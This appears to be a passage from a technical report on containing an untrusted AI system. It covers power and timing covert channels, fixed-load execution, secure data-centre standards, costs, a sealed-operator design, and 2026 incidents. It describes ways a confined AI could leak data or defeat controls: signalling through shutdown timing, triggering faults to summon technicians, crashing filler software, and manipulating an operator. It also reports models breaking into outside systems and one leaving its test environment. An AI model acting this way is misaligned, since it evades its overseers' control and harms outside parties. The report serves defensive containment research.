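| One hundredth | 49 seconds | 7,000 bits | 0.9 bits |
| One thousandth | 82 minutes | 71,000 bits | 9 bits |
| One ten-thousandth | 5.7 days | 710,000 bits | 89 bits |

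If the monitor has no advantage over the receiver, a shutdown comes too late to protect a short secret. If the monitor has 39 dB of cancellation, a shutdown stops a strong signal before a single bit gets out. A faint signal leaks more in total because the monitor takes so long to detect it. The defender therefore also has to limit how long the experiment runs, since a 64-bit key could leak within 5.7 days even with cancellation.

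The switch that cuts the power has to be separate hardware that the system can't reach. Cutting only the mains wouldn't stop the rack instantly, because the capacitors in NVIDIA's power supplies could run a 100-kilowatt rack for about a twentieth of a second. At 5,000 bits per second, another 235 bits could leak in that time. The switch should therefore disconnect the processors from the capacitors as well as from the mains.

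If each false alarm ends an experiment, staff may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold after a few of them. A system could also set off the alarm on purpose. If an outsider can tell in which minute of a 30-day experiment the power went off, the timing can carry up to 15 bits. To prevent this, the defender can feed the power into a resistor after a shutdown, so that the facility keeps drawing the same current and giving off the same heat until the scheduled end.

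## Constant-time code and fixed-load execution

A facility can hide when a shutdown happened by continuing to draw the same current afterwards. A defender could apply the same idea while the computer is running. If the computer's timing and power draw never depended on its work, the power cable would carry no message for a filter to remove or noise to mask. Programmers already write constant-time code to handle secrets, and data centre operators have started to smooth their power draw, though for a different reason.

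### Code that always takes the same time

Constant-time code has a running time that does not depend on the secret it handles. For example, a program might check a 16-byte password by comparing it with the guess byte by byte and stopping at the first difference. A guess with a wrong first byte fails after one step, and a guess with only the last byte wrong fails after 16, so the time taken reveals how many leading bytes were right. A constant-time version compares all 16 pairs, records whether any differed, and checks that record only at the end, so every guess takes 16 steps.

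In larger programs, the secret must not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads. Programmers also have to avoid arithmetic whose duration depends on the numbers. *DALC-CT* (2026) calls this extremely difficult, partly because the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, may put timing differences back in. Hardware can also add timing differences. For example, the ARM Cortex-M3 processor takes longer to multiply some numbers than others, according to *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025).

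A confined AI system that writes its own code can ignore the rules of constant-time code, and an ordinary computer doesn't enforce them. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argue that the operating system has to impose protection against timing leaks on every program, because a defence that relies on a program's cooperation can't confine one that refuses. Constant-time code is still useful in the defender's own software. For example, if a monitor shares a machine with the AI system, the timing of the monitor's encryption code shouldn't reveal its keys.

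### Constant time is not constant power

Even perfect constant-time code can vary in how much power it draws, and this can affect its timing. Modern processors adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and heat. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) found that the power a processor uses depends partly on the numbers it is working with, so its clock speed can depend on them too. The same constant-time program can then take slightly longer with one secret than with another.

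The team recovered a complete key from a constant-time version of SIKE, an encryption method, over a network and without measuring power. (Mathematicians later broke SIKE in an unrelated way.) On its website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, the team concludes that industry guidelines for constant-time code were insufficient on modern processors. Intel and AMD did not plan to change how their processors worked.

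In the team's tests, switching off the feature that raises the clock speed above its base level kept the speed fixed and stopped the leak. The team didn't recommend this to ordinary users because it slows the processor significantly, and warned that it might not work on every system. A defender confining an AI might accept the slower speed, but a fixed clock only stops power draw from affecting timing. The power draw still varies with the data, and anyone with a meter on the supply cable can measure it.

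### Timing that the system can't choose

Since a confined system might not write constant-time code, the layer beneath it has to control the timing. Researchers have worked on controlling timing this way since at least the early 1990s, mostly to stop one program from signalling to another on the same computer.

*Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (Hu, 1991) describes an early method, fuzzy time, which makes every clock available to a program noisy (Hu, 1992). On a secure operating system for VAX computers, programs received data and clock readings only at random moments, 20 milliseconds apart on average. Hu reported that this cut one channel between programs from more than 1,000 bits per second to under ten.

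The second figure came from a test in which Hu's colleagues wrote a pair of programs to use the channel and measured how fast they ran. Gray pointed out in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that this proves only that the channel can carry at least that much, since a better pair of programs might be faster. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity but couldn't. *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) later used a model to predict a leak of about 50 bits per second from a system of this kind, though not necessarily by the same route.

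Gray proposed an alternative that is easier to analyse. The hardware switches at random between a secure mode and a faster insecure mode, and the defender chooses how often it uses each. That choice determines the channel's capacity, and staying in secure mode all the time closes the channel.

Fuzzy time has a more basic weakness in the AI case, because it works largely by denying the receiving program an accurate clock, and a receiver outside the system can use its own.

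Deterministic execution also removes clocks, but it controls the outputs more strictly. *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (Aviram, Hu and colleagues, 2010) describes an operating system called Determinator, in which a job's results depend only on its inputs. A program with several parallel threads can build its own clock by making one of them count, so removing the system's clock isn't enough. Determinator lets threads exchange data only at fixed points in the program, so the order in which they finish can't affect the result.

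The only timing information left is how long the whole job took. The operator can limit that by returning results on a schedule. If a job may take up to a day and results go out only on the hour, the release time has 24 possible values and can carry at most 4.6 bits. If every result goes out after exactly 24 hours, the release time carries no information.

Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, extended this approach to ordinary operating systems. Deterland is a hypervisor that gives each virtual machine an artificial clock, which advances with the number of instructions executed. The hypervisor holds back all outputs until the end of a fixed interval. An outside observer can learn at most one bit per interval, namely whether the machine finished its share of work on time. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, this limits the leak to 10 bits per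 second, whatever program the machine runs, and an interval of 100 seconds would limit it to 0.01 bits per second.

Deterland can also leak nothing through timing if the operator assigns so little work to each interval that the machine always finishes, but the processor is then idle much of the time. A bigger obstacle for AI is that Deterland allows each virtual machine only one processor core and no direct access to other hardware, whereas AI models normally run on many graphics processors. The same principle could apply to a gateway that handles the system's outputs, but the software as built could not run a large model at a useful speed.

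Predictive mitigation needs no control over what happens inside the computer. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a device that sits between the computer and the outside and delays outputs so that their timing contains only a limited amount of information. The defender can choose any limit, but the delays slow the system. The device predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at the predicted time. If the prediction fails, the device switches to a new schedule, which in a common version doubles the expected delay.

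The doubling limits the total leak. Suppose a link sends one block of data a second, and the interval doubles permanently each time a block isn't ready. The first miss takes at least one second, the second two, and the third four. A 30-day experiment lasts about 2.6 million seconds, so it has room for at most 21 misses. Each miss could happen at any of up to 2.6 million times, so its timing can carry about 21.3 bits, and the total is at most about 450 bits, or 56 characters. If the interval stayed at one second, the pattern of blocks and gaps could carry 2.6 million bits. A system that used all 21 misses would also slow its link to one block every 24 days.

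Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, adapted the method to web servers by making separate predictions for different kinds of request. In their test, the limit on leakage was below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. In their formula, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, so a million requests would raise it by only about 20 per cent.

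### Sharing a processor in fixed turns

If a defender also runs trusted software, such as a monitor, on the same machine as the AI system, the operating system has to stop each from affecting the other's timing. seL4 is a small operating system core with machine-checked proofs that it keeps programs' data separate. Its proofs assume that each group of programs gets a fixed time slice in a fixed order, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), but they explicitly exclude timing channels. A program can still change how fast the next one runs by what it leaves in the processor's caches, the small, fast memories for recently used data.

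Ge and colleagues added "time protection" to seL4. It gives each group its own part of the larger caches, clears the smaller ones between turns, and makes every switch take as long as the slowest possible one. In one test, this reduced a leak from 395 bits per second to roughly 0.3, which they considered closed or negligible. That is a fair judgement for most computers, but 0.3 is three times the rate at which the Orange Book says administrators should be able to audit a channel. Like Hu's figure, it comes from a test rather than a proof.

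One Intel processor still had a larger leak, which the researchers blamed mainly on a feature that fetches data in advance, which software could not fully control. They left out the connection between processors and memory because they thought current hardware probably couldn't protect it. Their design therefore lets only one group run at a time when it has to stop deliberate signalling.

New hardware could clear more of the processor's hidden state. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave an open-source processor an instruction that resets everything a program might have left behind, except the data it is supposed to keep. The change increased the processor's area by only 0.13 per cent.

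The different methods slow work by very different amounts.

| Method | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy time | 5 to 6% of processor time; Hu didn't measure the effect on response times |
| Determinator | Almost none if parallel tasks rarely exchange data; more if they exchange it often |
| Deterland | Under 10% for heavy computation in some settings; inputs and outputs wait two to three intervals |
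| Predictive mitigation | Web pages took about 30% longer to load, or nearly three times as long with the coarsest predictions |
| Time protection in seL4 | Under 2% for most programs; 5.5% in the slowest test with every measure switched on |
| Processor with a reset instruction | About 2% |

Most of these slowdowns are too small to justify leaving the timing of a confined system's outputs uncontrolled. However, none of the methods makes the power draw constant, and Wistoff and colleagues explicitly exclude channels that use it.

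### Keeping a rack's power draw flat

Fixed-load execution means keeping hardware's activity and power draw the same whatever work it receives. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, provides some of the best evidence on how to do this with AI hardware. Its purpose was to protect electricity grids rather than to keep information secret.

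Tens of thousands of graphics processors may train one model in step, all computing at close to full power and then dropping to almost idle while they exchange results. The total power draw of one data centre can swing by tens of megawatts. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the variation occurred between 0.2 and 3 times a second, which is close to the natural frequencies of some generator shafts and long transmission lines. Power swings that match a natural frequency could make oscillations grow and damage equipment.

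The first remedy was filler computation. A program called Firefly monitors how busy each processor is and multiplies matrices (large grids of numbers) when the real work pauses. It could raise a processor to 100 per cent of its rated power and slowed the real work by less than 5 per cent, but it needed many ordinary processor cores just to handle the measurements.

Firefly can only react after it receives a measurement. The available measurements arrive 1 to 100 milliseconds late, and the most reliable ones are the slowest. With a 100-millisecond delay, a dip could begin and end before Firefly responded. The processor also doesn't report each program's activity separately, so Firefly has to pause periodically to check whether the real work has resumed. The real load is visible during these pauses.

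The second remedy is built into NVIDIA's GB200 processors. Their firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, can keep power above a chosen floor during a job. It reacts much faster than Firefly and needs no filler program. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature with the floor at 65 per cent of rated power. In a simulation based on their recorded training job, a 90 per cent floor increased energy use by 10.5 per cent.

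The floor can't go above 90 per cent of rated power, and brief peaks can reach at least 110 per cent, so power can still vary by at least 20 per cent of the rated level. The feature wears out, so the processor counts how much it is used. According to the study, the feature's expected life is reasonable for a processor that lasts five years, but a defender who ran it constantly at the highest setting should check the counter.

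The third remedy was energy storage in each rack, which wastes almost no energy but would cost too much to cover the start and end of a job. Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the regular swings, and filler or a power floor for the rest.

A method that satisfies a grid operator may do little for secrecy. The table shows how much information each power reading could carry, assuming that someone outside reads a 100-kilowatt rack's power once a second, to the nearest 10 watts, and that the program controls all the variation the defence still allows.

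| Range left free | Possible readings | Most information per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kW (no control) | 8,001 | 13 bits |
| 20 kW | 2,001 | 11 bits |
| 1 kW | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| 100 W | 11 | 3.5 bits |

The 20-kilowatt row corresponds to the 20 per cent that NVIDIA's feature leaves free. The swing is a quarter of its original size, which could matter to a generator, but the possible leak falls by only two bits out of 13. Even if the rack's power is held to within 100 watts, up to 3.5 bits per second could still leak, which is above the rate that the Orange Book describes as acceptable.

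Fixed load is much more useful in combination with a battery, because a smaller variation in load needs a much smaller battery to hide it. Keeping the power drawn from outside constant for 30 days while the load varies over an 80-kilowatt range would take, in the worst case, a 57,600-kilowatt-hour battery, equal to the batteries of 576 large electric cars. A one-kilowatt range would take 720 kilowatt-hours, or about seven cars' worth.

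### Equal work, unequal power

Firefly measures how much of the processor is busy and treats this as a guide to power. But two jobs that keep a processor equally busy can draw very different amounts of power. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same program on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, multiplying matrices of the same size but with different entries. The processor drew about 239 watts when every entry in a matrix had the same value and about 398 watts, or 67 per cent more, when the entries were random.

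The difference arises because a digital circuit uses extra energy when its inputs change. If the same number arrives again, few transistors switch, so power use depends on the order of the numbers as well as their values. The processor drew as much power with a fine mixture of half zeros and half random numbers as with a fully random matrix, but it drew less when the random numbers were in large blocks. The effect was smaller on an ordinary AMD processor, which drew 19 per cent more power with random numbers.

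A difference of 159 watts per graphics processor adds up to more than 11 kilowatts across 72 of them. A controller that monitored only activity would report a constant load throughout. There is no reason to expect the difference to be zero on other hardware, but a defender would have to measure it on the hardware actually in use, because the A100 is several generations old and the test used higher-precision arithmetic than most AI work.

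The same problem affects attempts to make an AI model's workload constant. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text goes to only a few of many sub-networks, so the work for each sub-network depends on the text. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compares doing only the necessary multiplications with padding every sub-network's batch to a fixed size with empty rows, which keeps the number of multiplications the same.

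With 25 per cent more rows than necessary, the padded method took 28.9 per cent longer on the largest batches, although it was faster on small ones. The padding was meant to improve efficiency, but it is also a form of fixed-load execution, so the result gives some idea of how much this can slow a computation. Padding doesn't guarantee constant power. If the empty rows contain zeros, the processor probably draws less power for them than for real data. Filling them with random numbers would narrow the gap, but the defender would still have to guess how much power the real data needed.

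Controlling power directly is safer. A device in the rack's power supply can measure the total current and send whatever the processors don't use through a resistor. This works whether the processors drew less because they were idle or because they were multiplying zeros. Like Firefly, the device takes time to react, but capacitors and filters can smooth out changes too fast for it.

The resistor makes the supply current constant, but the current inside the processors still varies, and so do the fields around them, so a defender who uses a resistor still needs shielding. Running filler computation on the processors would disguise those fields somewhat, but nobody could use that to calculate a limit on the leak without knowing exactly how the filler and the real work combine.

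### The energy bill

If a rack averages 70 per cent of full power and the defender holds it at 100 per cent, it uses 43 per cent more energy for the same work (1/0.7 = 1.43). That is much more than the 10.5 per cent increase in the Microsoft simulation, which used a lower power floor and a training job that ran close to full power most of the time.

For a 100-kilowatt rack, the extra 30 kilowatts come to 21,600 kilowatt-hours over a 30-day experiment, which costs about $2,200 at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, plus cooling. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million, a rack that lasts five years costs about $67,000 a month, so the wasted electricity adds roughly 3 per cent to that cost.

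Fixed load increases energy use by a much larger percentage when a system spends most of its time waiting. Researchers studying a confined AI may ask a question and then spend an hour reading the answer. If the rack averages 10 per cent of full power, fixed load multiplies its energy use by ten. The extra electricity would still cost only about $6,500 over 30 days, because the rack can't draw more than its maximum.

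Cost is a more serious objection for a large data centre. Holding a 100-megawatt site at full power when it would otherwise average 70 wastes 30 megawatts, which costs about $26 million a year at the same electricity price. The site would also need enough cooling to run at full power indefinitely. Fixed load therefore suits an experiment on a few racks much better than a commercial service.

A defender can save energy by capping peak power as well as filling periods of low load, for example by holding the rack at 80 per cent of full power. The heaviest work then takes longer, which may not matter to researchers who spend most of their time reading the answers.

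### Who controls the load

Whether a fixed load limits what a system can leak depends mainly on what controls the load. Firefly is software that runs on the same processor as the work it disguises. In the Microsoft study, the filler and the real work shared the processor in such a way that a fault in one could crash the other. A confined system might therefore stop the filler by causing an error, even without permission to switch it off. It could also compete with the filler for processor time, or change its own power draw in ways that the activity readings don't show. Firefly works well for its intended purpose because nobody expects a training job to interfere with it.

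The power floor in NVIDIA's firmware is harder to interfere with. But according to Choukse and colleagues, developers can adjust it from the server, and the cloud provider can adjust it through a separate management connection. A defender would have to disable adjustment from the server and keep the management connection on equipment that the AI system can't reach. The floor would then limit how much any program could vary the processor's power use, but that use could still vary by at least 20 per cent of the processor's power rating.

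A resistor with its own meter and controller, and no data connection to the rack, gives a much stronger limit. Even if the system studies the design and can choose any program, the remaining variation can't exceed what the controller's accuracy and speed allow. Someone outside with a better meter could still read that variation, so the defender needs the battery as well. The controller would also have to handle the rack's full range of power draw, because a program that drew more than the resistor could offset would show up on the supply cable.

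The timing defences also differ in what they need to keep secret and out of the system's reach. Fuzzy time depends on unpredictable ticks, but the VAX designers used lower-quality random numbers because they couldn't produce good ones fast enough. Deterland's one-bit limit needs no secret, but Deterland is a large program running beneath the system it confines, and a bug in it could let that system out. Even seL4's proofs did not cover the experimental version with time protection. A separate device that releases data at fixed times is simpler, so it is easier to check.

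Testing a finished rack has the same problem that Gray found with fuzzy time, because an untested program might leak more than any program in the test. The limit should be calculated from the largest and fastest change that the processors can physically make, and how much of that change the controller would miss.

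## The complete facility and what it costs in usefulness

A defender who wants to contain an AI system has to fit these safeguards into one building where people can still do useful work. Several organisations published designs or standards for secure AI facilities in 2026. Most of these documents aim to stop foreign spies from stealing an AI model, which requires many of the same walls and filters as containing one.

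### Facilities designed to keep spies out

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains unusually detailed requirements. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which could plausibly defeat the world's most capable state hackers. The standard is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Every computer with network access to a protected model must be in a "Red Zone" with radio shielding, conditioned power and no wireless devices. These computers share an air-gapped network. The computers that handle the model's weights (its parameters) are in smaller isolated networks within it, called Weight Enclaves.

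The draft leaves much of the physical protection undecided. One passage calls for shielded rack enclosures in the Weight Enclaves that meet NSA 94-106, the 100 dB specification, but an appendix lists the racks' attenuation as an open question, with a reduced specification as the alternative. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't settled which TEMPEST zone the rooms belong in, how to isolate power and cooling systems that Red Zones share, or whether each Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Until they do, nobody can calculate a residual rate for an SL5 facility.

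The power requirement is also vague. It calls for dedicated conditioning to prevent anyone from analysing the power line, but doesn't specify a method. An ordinary filter wouldn't be enough, because slow changes in the computer's load pass through it.

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat. This revision of their report has no measures specific to such models, though later ones probably will. They expect defences against spies to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned AI, and they are surely right about walls, doors and filters.

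The overlap is weaker for software. A Weight Enclave runs only code that people have tested and signed, which should stop a model from running a program it chose there. But the model still influences how much computation the approved program does, since a longer answer takes more. Experiments that the model writes run elsewhere in the Red Zone, on computers that don't need the shielded rack enclosures. The programs an AI system has most freedom to choose would therefore be less shielded than its weights. That makes sense for preventing theft, but a defender worried about deliberate signals should shield both.

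RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more specialised building, which would run trained models (inference) but not train new ones. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, can have a light source at one end of a fibre and only a detector at the other.

An ordinary network link sends confirmations back to the sender, and a program at the receiving end could signal through their timing. A diode on the incoming link removes that channel, whatever program is running. But the sender then gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data. The facility also needs an outgoing link for its answers. A diode on that link keeps attackers from getting in through it but doesn't limit what the answers contain.

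RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says existing technology is good enough to build them today, although it proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for an AI data centre that has to withstand a hostile state. They accepted intermittent service with delays, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible. They saw "limited upside" in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre, so they chose custom equipment.

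Most data centres follow more general standards. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used ones and found that they rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings. It suggested adapting SP 800-53, a catalogue of US government security controls, to AI, as the SL5 standard, published a month later, does. Under the catalogue's own entry on emissions, organisations should follow national policy according to how the government classifies their information. A private company's AI model usually has no such classification, so the entry gives the company little guidance.

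The US standards agency NIST has begun work on guidance for AI data centres, but its first draft doesn't fill this gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate project. It mentions side-channel attacks between customers who share hardware but proposes no shielding or limits on emissions, so an operator could follow all of its guidance and still have an unfiltered power cable.

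### What the parts cost

MIRI gives the only detailed cost estimate for any of these designs. It puts the parts for its defences at $35,000 to $150,000 for a unit of eight racks. At its assumed price of $4 million a rack, the racks cost $32 million, so the parts add 0.1 to 0.5 per cent to that cost. Little of this is for steel, since the sheet metal for the whole enclosure weighs about half a tonne and costs $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly. The estimate for the parts has a wide range mainly because the bulk price of power filters is uncertain.

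These prices assume mass production for AI data centres worldwide, so they would be higher for the first few facilities. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the kind of international agreement that could create enough demand for mass production. Under it, countries would have to report AI systems during and after training and get approval before using them.

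The estimate leaves out guards and destructive inspections, and it can't include fibre converters for a unit that trains models together with other units. Even at 1 per cent of the racks' price, those converters would cost $320,000, more than twice the highest estimate for all the other parts.

The table compares the cost of the parts with some of the other costs. The electricity figure assumes that the racks average 70 per cent of full power, as in the earlier calculation, and the guard figure assumes a cost of $50 an hour.

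| Item | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's parts, for eight racks | $35,000 to $150,000 | Once |
| Electricity wasted by fixed-load execution, for eight racks | $210,000 | Every year |
| One guard post, day and night | $438,000 | Every year |
| Ten racks destroyed by inspectors | $40 million | Every inspection |

A guard post costs the same whether it protects eight racks or 800. At a site with eight racks, the guard soon costs more than the parts. At a site with 800, the parts cost $3.5 million to $15 million and one post adds little, but a single destructive inspection costs more than all the parts. The defender could probably skip destructive inspections if the racks came from a trusted supplier, because software can't build a hidden transmitter.

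MIRI designed its defences for existing data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option. Both positions are reasonable, because a crew can put a sheet-metal enclosure around working racks, but adding a welded room, a shielded vestibule and a separate cooling circuit would mean rebuilding much of the site. The first version of the SL5 standard concentrates on this kind of work, which takes years to plan, so that an AI company can reach the full level of security within six months of deciding to.

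IAPS also expects private companies to spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a breach falls on others. Containment has the same problem, since an escaped AI system would mostly harm people outside the company that built it.

### Functions that a secure facility loses

Money can pay for guards and electricity, but even with an unlimited budget, a sealed facility does some things slowly and cannot do others at all.

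Software updates become slower because every program in a Weight Enclave needs testing and a digital signature before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. This seriously restricts people who study how a model works, because the result of one experiment usually suggests the next. If approval takes a day, a series of 20 experiments takes at least 20 days, even if each one runs for only a minute. The defender could approve a flexible set of research tools in advance, but more capable tools would make that approval a weaker guarantee.

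Remote maintenance also has to stop. Servers normally contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets engineers restart and repair the machine remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it also collects detailed readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. The battery and the water tank are there to hide these quantities. The management network therefore has to end inside the facility. Otherwise it would carry the readings out as exact digital values, which are much easier to use than anything a spy could measure on a pipe or cable.

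Technicians then have to come in person. Under the SL5 standard, two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs a continuous escort. Outside suppliers' engineers can still repair the equipment, but every visit takes up the time of cleared staff, who are hard to recruit and slow to vet.

Repairs may require many visits. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Suppose a site with 100,000 processors has one failure an hour. At the same rate, a rack of 72 processors would have one about every two months, and eight racks would have one a week, or about four during a 30-day experiment. If it takes a day each time to shut down, let people in, make the repair and test the shielding again, the experiment would lose about four days.

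Spare processors are a better answer, because the defender can move work to them and leave broken parts in place until the experiment ends. If a visit is unavoidable, it should happen on a date fixed in advance. Otherwise the system could cause a fault to bring people in and leak information through the time of their arrival.

Training across several sites may become impractical. Companies split training this way because a single site can run short of space, power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, links data centres with dedicated optical fibre to train one model across them. The SL5 standard confines each Weight Enclave to one building and bans direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

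A courier who carries drives holding 100 terabytes once a day moves plenty of data, averaging more than nine billion bits per second, but the delay is a problem. Processors that train a model together usually exchange results every few seconds, and a daily delivery would replace thousands of those exchanges with one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a form of training that needs only a daily exchange, but call the idea speculative. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough, and invite evidence either way.

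These losses are much easier to accept for some uses than others. A company that serves millions of customers could hardly operate with fixed software and intermittent service. A research group that wants to question one untrusted model for a month needs no second site and few updates, and can plan around the delays.

### Answers compared with leaks

Even a research group needs answers from the system, and these may carry more information than all the physical leaks combined. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it can choose each token from 100,000 possibilities, a token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An answer of 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 17,000 bits, so one such answer an hour could average nearly 5 bits per second.

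| What the system may send | Most information in each answer | Average rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, once an hour | 1 bit | 0.0003 |
| A score from 1 to 10, once an hour | 3.3 bits | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 tokens, once a day | 16,600 bits | 0.19 |
| 1,000 tokens, once an hour | 16,600 bits | 4.6 |
| 1,000 tokens, once a minute | 16,600 bits | 277 |

These are upper limits, and a readable answer carries less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. Shannon estimated that ordinary English contains roughly one bit per letter. A thousand tokens are about 4,000 characters, so a fluent answer of that length holds about 4,000 bits, or about one bit per second if the system sends one answer every hour. Most of those bits are the answer itself rather than a hidden message. But the defender can't calculate how much is hidden without knowing what an honest answer would have been,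 so any guarantee has to be based on the full 17,000 bits.

The comparison helps in deciding how much physical protection is worth buying. Suppose the answers go to the same outsiders who might pick up a leak. With one answer an hour, a physical leak of 0.5 bits per second raises the total reaching them from 4.6 to 5.1 bits per second. Eliminating that leak, at great expense, would reduce the total by about 10 per cent, while halving the length of the answers would reduce it by 45 per cent without any new equipment.

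Strict physical limits are more useful if the AI's answers go only to a few trusted people. If those readers work inside the facility and take no copies home, outsiders learn only what the readers remember and repeat. Even a leak of one bit per second could then be the largest flow of information out of the building.

The SL5 standard limits intended output with hardware that caps how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The cap holds even if an attack goes unnoticed, but it is meant to protect the weights from theft. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set a number. For a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, a cap of about 25,000 bits per second would make theft take ten years and would allow about three 1,000-token answers every two seconds. An AI system could send a great many messages at that rate, and the few thousand bits per second of physical leakage that MIRI tolerates would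 make little difference.

Anthropic has also considered outgoing bandwidth limits for servers that hold unencrypted weights, as an extra layer of protection for more capable models. Thiergart and colleagues point out that such a limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. They suggest processing results inside the enclave so that less has to leave, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning and sending only its conclusion. This also helps with containment, but the reasoning may be the best evidence of what the system is trying to do, so someone inside should read it before it is removed.

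### Sealing the operator in

If every answer carries information out, one option is to keep the person who reads it inside too. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). An operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, asks questions and scores the answers. The AI system learns to maximize its total score within the session, and opening the door ends the session.

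The room is meant to remove the system's motive for influencing the outside world. The walls prevent outside events from raising the system's score before the session ends, and the system's goal gives no weight to anything later. The system therefore gains nothing by sending a message to an accomplice or persuading the operator to leave. When the door opens, the operator can walk out with everything the system wrote, so the room only delays the release of information. The safety of that information depends on the system having had no reason to plan for its release.

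In one sketch of such a room, the operator is in a glass box surrounded by a vacuum. The computer and its power supply are in a concrete wall on the far side of the vacuum, and a second vacuum and a Faraday cage surround the wall. The operator reads a screen across the gap and replies by blocking laser beams. An oxygen tank supplies air, and ice on the floor keeps the room cool.

Ice can absorb the heat produced inside the facility during a session. Melting a kilogram of ice absorbs about 334 kilojoules, so one kilogram an hour is enough for the operator, who gives off about 100 watts. A 100-kilowatt rack would melt about 1.1 tonnes an hour. An eight-hour session would need nearly nine tonnes of ice and 800 kilowatt-hours of battery storage, which is awkward but possible. With the ice and batteries inside, no power cable or cooling pipe has to cross the boundary during the session. The vacuums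 are harder to build, because the walls around them have to withstand air pressure.

One objection to the proposal is again that unknown physics might let the computer affect matter outside the facility, even if no person is listening. Defenders of the design reply that this is extremely unlikely for a computer with a limited supply of energy.

Another objection is that a system with no reason to get out doesn't need a secure room, while a system that can't get out doesn't need to be safe but won't be very useful. The proposal partly escapes this dilemma because the room and the system's incentives support each other. The walls only have to make going through the outside world a worse way to get a high score than going through the operator in the room, which is far easier than containing the system perfectly.

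It also exposes the operator to manipulation, because influencing the operator becomes the easiest way to get a high score. A system could flatter, deceive or threaten the operator, and some of what it wrote could cause harm later even if the system never planned it. The mathematical result applies only after the system has learned for long enough, relies on an assumption about how much memory different models of the world require, and concerns an idealised learner that nobody could run in practice. Today's language models are trained differently, and developers can't assume that such a model has no goals beyond the current session.

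The loss of usefulness is severe in any case. One person can read only so much in eight hours and can't look anything up or ask a colleague. The arrangement might suit a few very important questions, such as how to design a safer system, but it couldn't support ordinary research.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

Recent failures of isolation had a much simpler cause than radio leaks or persuasion. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their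 tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier case at OpenAI. When a fault stopped a piece of test software from starting, the model left its test environment without being told to, so that it could finish the task.

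None of these models needed a covert channel, so the incidents are not evidence of how well an AI system could signal through a power cable. They do suggest that a defender should start with ordinary network connections. A one-gigabit network port carries data 10,000 times as fast as the transmission through 15 centimetres of concrete. A facility with 100 dB of shielding and one forgotten network cable is far less secure than an unshielded office with no network cable.

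The test environments also weren't air-gapped, because their isolation depended on settings rather than on the absence of a connection. Cybersecurity tests need a network for the model to explore, but the testers can build one from separate machines in the same room, with no cable or radio link to the outside. Before the model starts, someone who didn't set up the test should try to reach an outside server from inside and confirm that the attempt fails. This takes a few hours and would probably have prevented more harm in 2026 than any of the equipment in MIRI's estimate.

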